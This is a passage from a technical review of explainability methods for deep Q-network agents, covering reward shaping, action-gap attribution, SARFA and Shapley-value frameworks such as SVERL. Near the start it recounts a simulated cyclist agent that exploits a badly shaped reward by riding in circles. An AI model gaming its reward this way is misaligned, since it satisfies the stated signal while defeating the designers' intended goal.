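where the sum runs over all states s′, and p is the probability of finding the agent in s′ when it follows its policy and the visible variables have their current values. A change of policy can therefore change the credits even if the Q-network stays the same. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the duplicated example are not two sensors but the robot's charge and its distance from the edge of the work area, and that they match only because of the route the robot normally takes. If it starts to wander at random and the two become independent, the conditional credits in the same state go from 2 and 2 to 4 and 0.

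## Crediting a Q-value is not the same as explaining a choice

With a zero baseline, the battery gets most of the credit for Q(Right) in the state b = 1, d = 0.5, yet it doesn't affect the robot's choice to turn right. Both Q-values contain the term 10 + 4b, so a change in charge changes both by the same amount, and only the sign of d determines which is higher.

The same can happen in any DQN. If we add a function f(s) that depends only on the state to the Q-value of every action, the greedy policy stays the same. But by linearity, each input's credit changes by its credit for f. Since f can be any function of the state, two agents can behave identically in every state while their Q-values have completely different attributions.

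This matters more when the part of the Q-values shared by all actions is larger. In Seaquest, the average state value was about 375 times the average gap between the Q-values of the best two actions.

### Reward shaping

Engineers regularly change an agent's rewards to help it learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. One common method shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, and the shifted values predict the return under the changed rewards.

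Careless reward shaping changes what the agent learns to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds to each reward

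F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from s to s′. Riding away from the goal now costs what riding towards it earned, so without discounting a full circle earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy whatever the potential. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The proof takes a few lines, which Klassen sets out. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

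Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The optimal Q-values under the shaped reward are therefore the original ones minus Φ(s). Klassen notes that the identity also holds for the Q-values of any fixed policy, which matters because few trained agents are optimal.

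Suppose that the robot's designer chooses Φ = 4b. If γ is 0.9 and the battery stays full, each step adds 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 to the reward. Over an endless run the discounted total is −0.4/(1 − 0.9) = −4, which is −Φ, as the theorem requires. The new Q-values are

Q(Left) = 10 − d

Q(Right) = 10 + d

The battery's credit for Q(Right) falls from 4 to 0, and the robot acts as before. A different potential can remove the bearing's credit too. With Φ = 4b + d, Q(Right) is 10 in every state, so neither variable gets any credit for it. The bearing still decides the turn, because Q(Left) is now 10 − 2d.

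In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) trained DQNs with a potential much like 4b. The agents played Taxi, a small grid game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. The potential was a weighted sum of 19 state features, and training alternated between learning its weights and training the agent. Averaged over ten runs, the feature for having the passenger in the taxi had the largest weight. Kim and colleagues also froze a learned potential and used it to train an ordinary DQN, which converged in all five runs, compared with four of five without shaping. A difference of one run is weak evidence that shaping helped, but it doesn't affect the theorem. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the exact Q-values, so the shaped agent's Q-values give less credit to having the passenger on board, even though the same policies are optimal with and without shaping. Actual networks only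 approximate these values, so the drop in credit would also be approximate.

The shift can also arise without any change to the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose Q-values start at Φ makes the same updates as a learner with shaped rewards. The proof also shows that, for a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable, even though their Q-values still differ by Φ(s). A deep network generalises across states, so the match would be less exact for a DQN than for a table of values.

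The original credits were still correct. A full battery raised the predicted return by 4 before shaping, and the added rewards then cancelled that effect. But a feature's share of the prediction should not be read as a reason for the turn.

### Attributing the action gap

The simplest remedy is to choose a target in which the shared part cancels. For the robot's two actions, the action gap is

Q(Right) − Q(Left) = 2d

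which is 1 in the state b = 1, d = 0.5 and 0 at the zero baseline. By linearity, the battery gets a credit of 4 − 4 = 0 and the bearing 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Adding f(s) to both Q-values leaves these numbers unchanged, so shaping does not affect them either.

The gap depends on which alternative the chosen action is compared with, so changing the alternative can change which feature explains the choice. Suppose the robot has a third action, Dock, which sends it to recharge and has a Q-value of 12 in every state. With a full battery and d = 0.5, Right still has the highest Q-value, at 14.5. The gap between Right and Dock is 4b + d − 2, so its credits are 4 for the battery and 0.5 for the bearing. The battery is therefore the main reason the robot chose Right over Dock, although it chose Right over Left because of the bearing.

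| Target | Credit of b | Credit of d |
|---|---|---|
| Q(Right) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Q(Right), shaped with Φ = 4b | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q(Right), shaped with Φ = 4b + d | 0 | 0 |
| Q(Right) − Q(Left), with or without shaping | 0 | 1 |
| Q(Right) − Q(Dock), with or without shaping | 4 | 0.5 |

The last row also shows that the battery still affects the choice between Right and Dock after shaping removes its credit for Q(Right). Shaping with Φ = 4b turns Q(Dock) into 12 − 4b, so the battery's effect on the choice now appears in the value of Dock.

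An analyst who doesn't want to pick one alternative can average the gaps. Over Left and Dock, the battery gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and the bearing (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The average depends on which actions are on the list, including poor ones that the agent would never take. If the designer added four more buttons that did the same thing as Left, the battery's average would fall to 4/6, or about 0.67, even though the robot would behave the same way. The runner-up is usually a better choice of alternative, since it is the action the agent came closest to taking.

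Small gaps between Q-values make sampling error a problem for methods such as KernelSHAP, which estimate credits from random samples. An error of 1 percent in a Q-value of 15 is 0.15, almost four times the average gap in Seaquest, so subtracting two separately estimated attributions could leave mostly noise. It is safer to calculate the gap for each masked input and then attribute the gap, because both Q-values then use the same sample of masks and most of the shared error cancels.

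A small gap between two actions' Q-values can also hide a difference in when rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the predicted return into the rewards expected at each future step. In one Seaquest state, it compares doing nothing with firing. The difference in expected reward has one positive and one negative spike, after which the two forecasts converge. The long-run totals are nearly equal, so an attribution of the gap alone would miss the difference in timing.

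### Separating value from advantage

The dueling network of Wang and colleagues appears to make this subtraction unnecessary, since it has a separate branch for each quantity. The Enduro maps show the size of each branch's slopes:

value map: |∂V(s)/∂s|

advantage map: |∂A(s, a*)/∂s|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage

Whether the two maps really separate the state's worth from the reasons for acting depends on how the network joins the branches. Simply adding them would not determine either one, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a constant added to V and subtracted from A leaves every Q-value the same. That constant can differ from state to state, so it is the function f(s) again, now hidden inside the network. They therefore subtract the mean advantage:

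Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean of A(s, a′) over all actions

For the robot with two actions, this makes V equal to the mean of the two Q-values, 10 + 4b. The actual value of the state under the greedy policy is 10 + 4b + |d|, because the robot takes the better direction. At d = 0.5 the value branch is too low by 0.5, and it gives the bearing no credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the branches are off by a constant and accept this because training is more stable. A map of the value branch therefore only approximates a map of the state's value.

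The advantage branch has a less obvious problem. Its raw outputs could be 7b + d for Right and 7b − d for Left. Subtracting their mean removes 7b, so the Q-values are correct, but before the subtraction, the gradient for Right is 7 for the battery and 1 for the bearing. The formula for the map does not include the subtraction. Anyone repeating the experiment can avoid this problem by taking the gradient after subtracting the mean, when the advantage for Right is d and has no battery term.

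Subtracting the mean also works for an ordinary DQN, since it requires only the Q-values. Subtracting the maximum, which gives the advantage in its strict sense, works badly because an action's advantage is then 0 in every state where that action is best. Small changes to the input therefore don't change the advantage, and its gradient is zero. For image inputs, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, treats the estimate of the state's value and the choice of action as separate things for a saliency map to capture, and recommends different methods for them.

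### SARFA

A masking method can build the comparison between actions into its score. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which is designed to do this. The paper's main example is a chess position in which White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop.

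Removing White's own queen from the board lowers the value of nearly every move by a similar amount. Iyer and colleagues' method records the drop in one Q-value, so it highlights the queen even though the piece plays no part in the trap. Greydanus and colleagues' squared score has the same weakness. For the robot's two Q-values, it gives the battery ½(4² + 4²) = 16 and the bearing ½(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25, even though only the bearing affects the turn.

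SARFA starts by converting the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

The share of an action depends only on the differences between Q-values, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. For a masked state s′ and the chosen action â, the first ingredient of the score is the fall in the chosen action's share:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

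Puri and colleagues call this specificity. The second ingredient, relevance, concerns the other actions. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, calculates the softmax shares of the rest before and after masking, and measures how far they have moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. It then sets

K = 1/(1 + D)

and takes the harmonic mean of the two ingredients:

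S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Because a harmonic mean is low whenever either of the values it combines is low, a feature scores high only if removing it makes the chosen action look worse and leaves the ranking of the other actions mostly unchanged.

The robot's Q(Right) exceeds Q(Left) by 1, so Right has a share of 0.731. Setting the battery to 0 lowers both Q-values by 4, which leaves the share unchanged, so Δp is 0 and the battery scores 0. Setting the bearing to 0 makes the Q-values equal and the share 0.5, so Δp is 0.231. Left is the only other action, so its share among the remaining actions is 1 both before and after, D is 0 and K is 1. The bearing scores 2 × 0.231/1.231, or about 0.38. SARFA thus picks out the same variable as the action gap.

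Adding Dock makes the relevance term affect the scores. Masking the battery now makes Dock the best action, and Right's share falls from 0.69 to 0.17, so Δp is 0.52. Dock also overtakes Left, which makes D about 1.32 and K about 0.43, and the battery's score is 0.47. The bearing scores 0.36. The battery still scores higher, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between the raw changes in share (0.52 against 0.22).

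That penalty is debatable. In the chess example, removing a black pawn on c6 makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive. In their summary of the method, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), Puri and colleagues call the pawn irrelevant, since Bb6's share falls only because Bb4's rises. That is sensible when explaining what makes Bb6 a good move. But the pawn is part of why the program preferred Bb6 to Bb4, and attributing the gap in value between those two moves would give it credit. The robot's battery is a similar case, since an empty one would make docking the better option.

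The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every Q-value by 10 without changing the optimal policy, but with two actions the bearing's score rises from 0.38 to 0.67. Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers it to 0.05. If masking a feature closes a gap of 0.04 between the two actions' Q-values, a size that would be typical of Seaquest, the feature scores only 0.02. SARFA scores are therefore hard to compare between agents with different rewards, and a faint map doesn't imply that the choice was insensitive to the input.

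Two details of the formula need care in an implementation. If masking a feature makes the chosen action look better, Δp is negative and the harmonic mean is no longer meaningful. The order of the distributions in D also affects the score. Puri and colleagues put the masked state first, whereas *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* puts the original state first. In the Dock example, the second order would change the battery's score from 0.47 to 0.44.

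Puri and colleagues' own results are strongest for chess. They asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and took the majority view. SARFA identified these pieces better than Greydanus and colleagues' method or Iyer and colleagues' method. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen important piece outscored a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92 percent of the time. Removing a random unimportant piece from each position did not change this figure. The harmonic mean also did better than either of the two quantities it combines, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum.

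In a second test, forty club-level players, rated between 1600 and 2000, tried to solve fifteen puzzles with or without a saliency map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, but by these figures they were much worse. SARFA's maps still gave a substantial gain of about 16 percentage points over no map. This shows that they contain useful hints about chess, but it does not show whether they reflect what the program calculated. Agreement with experts has the same limitation, because a program could find the right move for reasons no expert would recognise, and a faithful map would then score poorly.

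The evidence from the other games is a set of selected pictures. In a Go position, SARFA highlighted a group of four white stones under attack and the black stones around it, whereas Greydanus and colleagues' method highlighted almost every stone on the board. In Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, SARFA's maps highlighted smaller regions than theirs did. A smaller region is easier to read, but it could leave out something the agent used.

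None of the agents tested was a DQN. The chess results came mostly from Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible moves, the Go agent was MiniGo, and the Atari agents were the actor-critic agents of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA can run on all of them because it needs only a score for each action, but these results don't show how accurate it is on DQNs. That requires independent tests such as *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Puri and colleagues also list limitations that SARFA shares with other masking methods. It cannot credit an empty square, because there is nothing on it to remove, and it may produce impossible positions. It also masks one feature at a time, so the robot's two interchangeable batteries would each score 0.

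### Counterfactual Shapley values

Shapley values can handle interchangeable inputs, and they can take the gap as their target. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, call the result counterfactual Shapley values. The value of a coalition C is the difference between the best action a* and an alternative a when only the inputs in C are available:

v(C) = Q_C(s, a*) − Q_C(s, a)

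A second version averages this difference over the alternatives. Linearity also applies to these differences, so only the choice of target is new.

Shi and colleagues compute the coalition values in an unusual way, by training a separate agent for every subset of the inputs instead of filling in the hidden ones. This avoids feeding a network impossible states, but the credits then describe how much an agent could gain from having a variable, whereas masking or filling in inputs tests how one existing network uses it. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since 20 variables would require about a million agents.

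Their first example is a grid of nine squares in which the best move is always to the right. In the corner square (0, 0), the ordinary credits for moving right are 3.2 for the row and 7.8 for the column. When moving right is compared with moving up, which leaves the agent where it is because of the wall, the credits are 0 for the row and 2 for the column. The row gets no credit, which is right for explaining a sideways move. When moving right is compared with moving down, the credits are −1.1 and 3.1, although moving down is worth just as much as moving up and differs only in the square it leads to.

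Shi and colleagues argue that ordinary Shapley values can rank the row above the column, and cite one square where the row's credit is 5.5 and the column's is 3.5. In their table, those figures belong to the second-best action. For the best action, the column has the larger credit in all nine squares. The example therefore supports only the weaker claim that ordinary values give the row considerable credit that has nothing to do with the choice.

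These grid results also use a different target from the gap in Q-values. They compare V(s*), the value of the square the best action leads to, with V(s′), the value of the square the alternative leads to. Reward shaping can change this comparison because it lowers the first value by Φ(s*) and the second by Φ(s′), which cancel only if the potentials are equal. The comparison also leaves out the immediate rewards of the two actions. The gap in Q-values has neither problem, and Shi and colleagues recommend it for environments where the next state is hard to predict.

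They use it for Taxi. In a state where dropping off the passenger is the best action, the average credits are −1.3 and −0.4 for the taxi's two coordinates, −0.02 for the passenger's location and 0.2 for the destination, which add up to −1.52. If the empty coalition has a value of 0, as Shi and colleagues say is typical, the efficiency axiom requires the credits to add up to the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of the alternatives. That gap can't be negative, so either the empty coalition had some other value or the retrained agents had not learned accurate Q-values. In both cases, it would be unwise to rely on the conclusion that the destination was the crucial variable.

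Later work has mostly moved from explaining differences between two Q-values to explaining the policy's output. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a model to draw saliency maps such that hiding everything outside the highlighted area preserves the agent's policy output. The training contrasts features that favour the chosen action with features that favour other actions. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explanations of behaviour, outcome and prediction, and use the probability of the action to explain behaviour. *ReShap* (2026) likewise calculates Shapley values for the policy's output, and warns that naive masking can create states unlike any the agent was trained on.

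An action's probability doesn't change when all the Q-values shift by the same amount, and attributing it doesn't require choosing another action for comparison. But a DQN's greedy policy has only the probabilities 0 and 1, so attributing them can't distinguish a clear preference from a near tie. A softmax over the Q-values would distinguish the two, but the agent doesn't use those probabilities to act, and they depend on the scale of the rewards.

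### When the raw Q-value is the right target

A Q-value is still a prediction of return, and sometimes that prediction needs explaining. An operator may use it to decide whether to send the robot on a job, or to raise an alarm when the expected return falls below a threshold. In these cases, the part of the Q-value that all actions share matters most, but the action gap cancels it out.

Overestimation is the clearest case. Suppose the true expected returns are 10 + 2b − d for Left and 10 + 2b + d for Right, while the network still predicts 10 + 4b − d and 10 + 4b + d. With a full battery, both predictions are too high by 2. The gap between them is correct, so an attribution of the gap does not reveal the error. The attribution of Q(Right) credits the battery with 4, which at least points to the variable responsible.

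The battery's credit would be 4 even if full batteries really were that valuable, so the credit alone cannot show how much of it is error. To find the error, the analyst needs observed returns from many states to estimate the average return. Subtracting this estimate from the Q-value leaves 2b, and the battery's credit for that difference is 2. Because the attribution is linear, this credit equals the battery's credit for the Q-value minus its credit for the estimated return.

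An error shared by all actions in one state may also affect choices in earlier states, because Q-learning updates each action's value from the next state's highest Q-value. Suppose one action leads to a state with a full battery and another to a state with b = 0. If the network overvalues the full-battery state by 2 and γ is 0.9, the next updates will push the value of the action that leads there towards a target that is 1.8 too high. This favours that action in the earlier state, even though the error was the same for every action in the later one. Reward shaping avoids this only because the added rewards exactly offset the shift in the values, which doesn't happen with an ordinary error.

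## Small worlds where the right answer can be computed

In a world with only a few states, a program can list every state, count how often the agent visits each one, and compute the exact return the agent would get if it couldn't see one of its variables. Attributions can then be compared with the facts they are supposed to describe. Beechey and colleagues built a series of such worlds in 2023 and extended the work in 2025. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), uses the same Shapley formula for every target and changes only the coalition value, which they call the characteristic function.

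### Coalition values for behaviour, outcome and prediction

For a behaviour explanation, the coalition value is the average probability of an action over the states that match the visible variables:

π_C(s, a) = Σ p(s′ given s_C) π(s′, a)

Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to action a in state s′. The program finds p by conditional fill-in. It keeps the states that match the visible values and rescales the frequencies of the agent's visits to them so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot's goal lies to the right half the time, whatever the battery level. The probability of turning right is then 0.5 when nothing or only the battery level is visible, and 1 once the bearing is visible. The bearing therefore gets a credit of 0.5 and the battery gets none.

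A prediction explanation averages the predicted return in the same way. This prediction can be a Q-value, as in the conditional coalition value defined earlier, or the state value, as in the 2025 framework.

For an outcome explanation, the coalition value is instead the expected return from state s when the agent chooses its action with the probabilities π_C(s, a) every time it visits s and follows its usual policy in all other states. The 2023 paper calls this target performance. Since the agent lacks information only in s, any change in the return must come from acting differently there.

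Outcome and prediction explanations both concern the return, but in a prediction explanation a forecaster sees only part of the state while the agent sees all of it, whereas in an outcome explanation the agent itself sees only part and may act worse as a result. An analyst can therefore calculate prediction credits from a network and a record of visited states. Outcome credits also require an estimate of the return when the agent acts differently, which must come from a model of the environment, new runs of the agent, or stored experience that covers the relevant states and actions.

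### A variable with credit and no effect

Gridworld-A, from the 2023 paper, is a grid two squares wide and three squares high. Both squares in the top row are goals. The agent acts in the other four states, with 1 and 2 in the bottom row and 3 and 4 in the middle row. The state variables are the coordinates x and y. Each action gives a reward of −1, reaching a goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. Going north is best in all four states, and the Q-values for North in states 1 to 4 are 8, 8, 9 and 9.

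Each episode starts in a randomly chosen bottom square and passes through the middle square above it, so the agent visits all four states equally often. The table shows the coalition values for state 1, where x = 1 and y = 1.

| Visible variables | Matching states | Average Q-value of North | Actual return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
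| x and y | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Revealing y lowers the average Q-value by 0.5 whether y is revealed before or after x, so y gets a credit of −0.5 and x gets 0. But the agent goes north and earns 8 regardless of which features it can see, so x and y both get zero credit for its behaviour and for the outcome.

The fill-in rule can't be the cause of the discrepancy, because x and y are independent here, so marginal fill-in gives the same numbers. The −0.5 is also correct. Someone who learns that the agent is in the bottom row should lower their forecast by 0.5, because the goal is one step further from there than from the middle row.

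Attributing an action gap removes the discrepancy only for some alternative actions. North's Q-value is exactly 1 higher than the runner-up's in every state, so neither variable gets any credit for that gap. The gap between North and South is 1 in the bottom row, where going south only wastes a step, and 2 in the middle row, where it also takes the agent further from the goal. In state 1, y gets −0.5 for this gap too, because the size of the gap varies with y even though the agent always chooses North.

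### The same road sign under three targets

In the self-driving car example, the credits differ across all three targets. Beechey and colleagues (2025) calculate them for two junctions. At the first, the sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, written (R, 10), and the car turns right. At the second, it shows a left arrow and 2 miles, written (L, 2), and the car turns left and arrives. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the trip.

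| State | Target | Nothing visible | Either variable visible | Both visible | Credit of direction | Credit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, 10) | Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (R, 10) | Outcome: actual return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (R, 10) | Prediction: forecast return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (L, 2) | Behaviour: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
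| (L, 2) | Outcome: actual return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (L, 2) | Prediction: forecast return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return. It lowers the forecast because a right arrow or a distance of 10 miles means the car is still far away. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, and its average return would fall from 9 to 4.

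The behaviour credits, however, assign half the total to the distance, even though the car in the story follows the arrow and ignores the distance. The car visits only two states, and either variable alone identifies which one it is in. Conditional fill-in therefore treats the two variables as equally informative, just as it gave equal credit to the robot's two matching charge sensors when the network read only one of them.

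Beechey and colleagues show how much this rule matters by comparing two agents that act identically when they can read the whole sign. Agent A follows the arrow and guesses if it is hidden. Agent B can work out the turn from either variable and guesses only if both are hidden. For the right turn at the first junction, Agent A's credits are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, while Agent B's are 0.25 each. For the outcome at the second junction, Agent A's credits are 5 and 0, and Agent B's are 2.5 each. The conditional rule always gives Agent B's credits, even if the car is Agent A.

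The argument for the rule is that, of all the policies that use only the visible variables, the averaged policy π_C is closest to the original in mean squared error. That supports using π_C to summarize what an observer can learn from the visible variables, but it doesn't establish how the agent would act with a sensor covered. A DQN with a missing input receives some number in its place and picks the action with the highest Q-value, rather than averaging its decisions over matching states.

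The alternatives also have problems. Retraining an agent for every subset of the variables, as Shi and colleagues do, may fail to converge when too much is hidden, and it solves a new problem instead of describing the original agent. A special placeholder value is better only if the network learned during training that it means "unknown". Marginal fill-in would give the distance no credit if the car uses only the arrow, but it would evaluate the policy on signs such as (R, 2), which the car never encounters. Exact calculation removes sampling error from the credits, but the analyst still has to choose among these methods.

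### When one action's credits are not enough

A behaviour credit concerns the probability of a single action, and a variable can make both the right action and a wrong one more likely. In another of the 2025 examples, an agent walks clockwise around four squares, each with a number and a colour. Squares 3 and 4 are both green, but the agent goes north in square 3 and west in square 4. In square 3, the number alone identifies the square, while the colour alone leaves two possibilities.

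| Action in square 3 | Credit of the number | Credit of the colour |
|---|---|---|
| North (chosen) | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| West | −0.375 | 0.125 |

The colour raises the probability of the wrong action as much as that of the right one. An analyst who looked only at the chosen action would see a small credit for the colour and think it helpful.

The effect on the return depends on how bad the wrong action is. In one state of Gridworld-C, a slightly larger grid from 2023, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to performance because x also makes the worst action more likely. Beechey and colleagues use this case to argue that attributions of a policy don't identify the variables an agent needs to do well.

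### A forced move with no prediction credit

Beechey and colleagues consider a Tic-Tac-Toe agent that plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent. In one position, the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must block the third square or lose. The outcome explanation gives the most credit to the two noughts, since an agent that couldn't see them would probably play elsewhere. The prediction explanation gives every square zero credit.

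The zeros are correct. Perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so every position the agent visits has a value of 0. A forecaster can predict the draw without looking at the board, so no square adds any information.

This result applies to the value of the state, whereas a DQN would output a separate Q-value for each square it could mark. The Q-value of marking the bottom-centre square is 0 in this position, where that move blocks the line, but −1 in any position where the agent needs to block a different square. If the agent visits such positions, the average Q-value with nothing visible is below 0, and the credits for this output must add up to a positive number. Tic-Tac-Toe is therefore a strong example against explaining an agent through its state values, but a weaker one against using the Q-values of individual actions.

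### Credits with opposite signs

Information can help an agent choose well even when it is unfavorable. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. After each guess, it learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. In one episode, the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. It learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as the possible codes.

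The agent guesses BA next, and the clue gets a large positive credit for both behaviour and outcome because it narrows the choice to two codes. Its prediction credit is large and negative because a clue of 0 would have left only BB, and the agent could then have expected a higher return. Someone who read the prediction credit as a measure of usefulness would conclude that the clue had hurt the agent.

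All of these credits agree at the final guess, when the clues leave AB as the only possible code. The clues make the right guess more likely and raise both the return and the forecast.

Outcome credits can also be negative, which means that an agent does worse on average when it knows the variable. The 2023 paper reports a case in Taxi, where the reward is −1 for each step, 20 for a successful delivery and −10 for a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. The taxi is empty, the passenger is waiting at one corner and the destination is at another. The destination's credit is negative. Beechey and colleagues explain that an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive towards the destination, which is the wrong way. The actual agent sees both variables and doesn't make this mistake. The negative credit comes from coalitions in which the passenger's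 location is hidden, so it is not a reason to remove the destination from the agent's inputs.

In 2025, Beechey and colleagues offered this explanation only as a possible reason for a small negative behaviour credit. They also corrected an error in their 2023 account of the taxi's coordinates. They had written that y contributed more than x because an agent that knew x but not y might attempt a pick-up in the wrong square and receive the penalty. But the two credits had accidentally been swapped, and x has the larger one. The reasoning had sounded convincing because it described a real interaction between the variables. As they point out, it covered only some of the coalitions, whereas a Shapley value averages over all of them.

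Their handling of Minesweeper is a better example to follow. On a 4 by 4 board with two hidden mines, the unopened squares that contain mines get negative outcome credits. They suspected that this happens because seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. To test this, they attributed the probability of opening each square and found that every unopened square raised the probability that the agent would open it, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

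### Do value attributions have "no relation" to behaviour?

Beechey and colleagues claimed in 2023 that Shapley values of a value function "have no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". The claim matters for DQNs, because they output value estimates, and for earlier traffic-signal and power-grid studies that applied SHAP to value functions.

The argument behind the claim is sound. When a variable is hidden, the calculation averages forecasts that all assume an agent with full information. It does not account for how the agent would act without the variable, so its credits cannot measure the effect of losing it. Two examples confirm this. In Gridworld-A, a variable that has no effect receives credit, and in Tic-Tac-Toe, squares that force a move receive none.

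Both worlds are extreme cases because the policy is constant in Gridworld-A and the state value is constant in Tic-Tac-Toe. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are uncommon. They add a random grid with 80 states, in which the value-function credits persistently differ from the performance credits. This difference makes it unsafe to substitute one for the other, but it doesn't rule out a relationship between them.

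In one of their own examples from 2025, an agent rolls two dice and may then re-roll either, both or neither. After each action, the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 1 if the dice add up to at least 10. With a 3 and a 6, the prediction credits are −0.22 for the 3 and 0.23 for the 6, and the agent re-rolls the 3. In all 36 states, a die has a negative credit if and only if the best policy re-rolls it.

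The accompanying description of that policy incorrectly has the agent re-roll every die below 5. A 4 and a 6 already add up to 10, so keeping both is better. Under the rules, the reported value of 0.67 for a 3 and a 6 is correct for an agent that keeps a 4 and a 6, while an agent that re-rolled the 4 would get 0.625. When the dice show a 4 and a 6, the 4 gets a credit of about +0.015, so the pattern still holds.

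In the dice game, a die's credit is linked to whether the agent re-rolls it, because re-rolling directly replaces a bad value with a new one and good dice are worth keeping. This link doesn't carry over to other worlds. In the middle row of Gridworld-A, y has a prediction credit of +0.5, but the agent goes north, which changes y.

Beechey and colleagues take a milder position in the 2025 paper. They treat prediction as a legitimate target alongside behaviour and outcome, useful for identifying the variables that help someone estimate the return. They also suggest that prediction credits might help to improve a policy by showing which variables the agent should try to change. They still warn against reading these credits as explanations of what the agent does.

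The evidence supports only the milder version. A DQN agent acts by comparing its Q-values, so anyone who knew all of them in every state would know the whole policy, and "no relation" is clearly too strong. The problem is inferring behaviour from the credits for a single Q-value. Outcome credits add information that no attribution of the Q-values can provide, because they depend on what happens in the environment after the agent acts differently.

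### From exact values to a DQN

Most of the SVERL examples explain optimal policies, which a planning algorithm computed from complete knowledge of the world. These policies have none of the overestimated values or arbitrary behaviour in rare states that a trained DQN can have. Minesweeper is an exception, because its policy was trained by Q-learning. It has about 175,000 states and 16 variables, which form 65,536 coalitions. This is close to the limit of exact calculation, and Beechey and colleagues had to estimate the returns for the outcome credits by simulation.

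FastSVERL, by Beechey and Şimşek, extends the calculation to neural networks by training further networks to estimate the credits. To explain behaviour, one network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from a state in which an impossible value replaces each hidden variable. With only partial information, its best prediction is the average of those probabilities over the matching states, which is the coalition value. A second network learns to output the credits, using the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the variables so that the credits add up to the required total.

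Prediction works the same way. For outcomes, FastSVERL also has to learn the return of an agent that loses information in one state, for every combination of state and visible variables. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the training objectives for behaviour and prediction yield the exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the optimum. They have no such proof for the outcome coalition values, which they learn with a method similar to DQN's.

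They tested the method on a DQN agent that plays Mastermind with two-letter codes and two guesses. This game has 8 state variables and 53 states, so they could also calculate the exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour coalition values, the outcome coalition values and the outcome credits. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is small for returns that range from −2 to 1 but would be large for a behaviour credit such as the car's 0.25. The mean is also taken over all states and variables, so the errors could be larger for a few of them.

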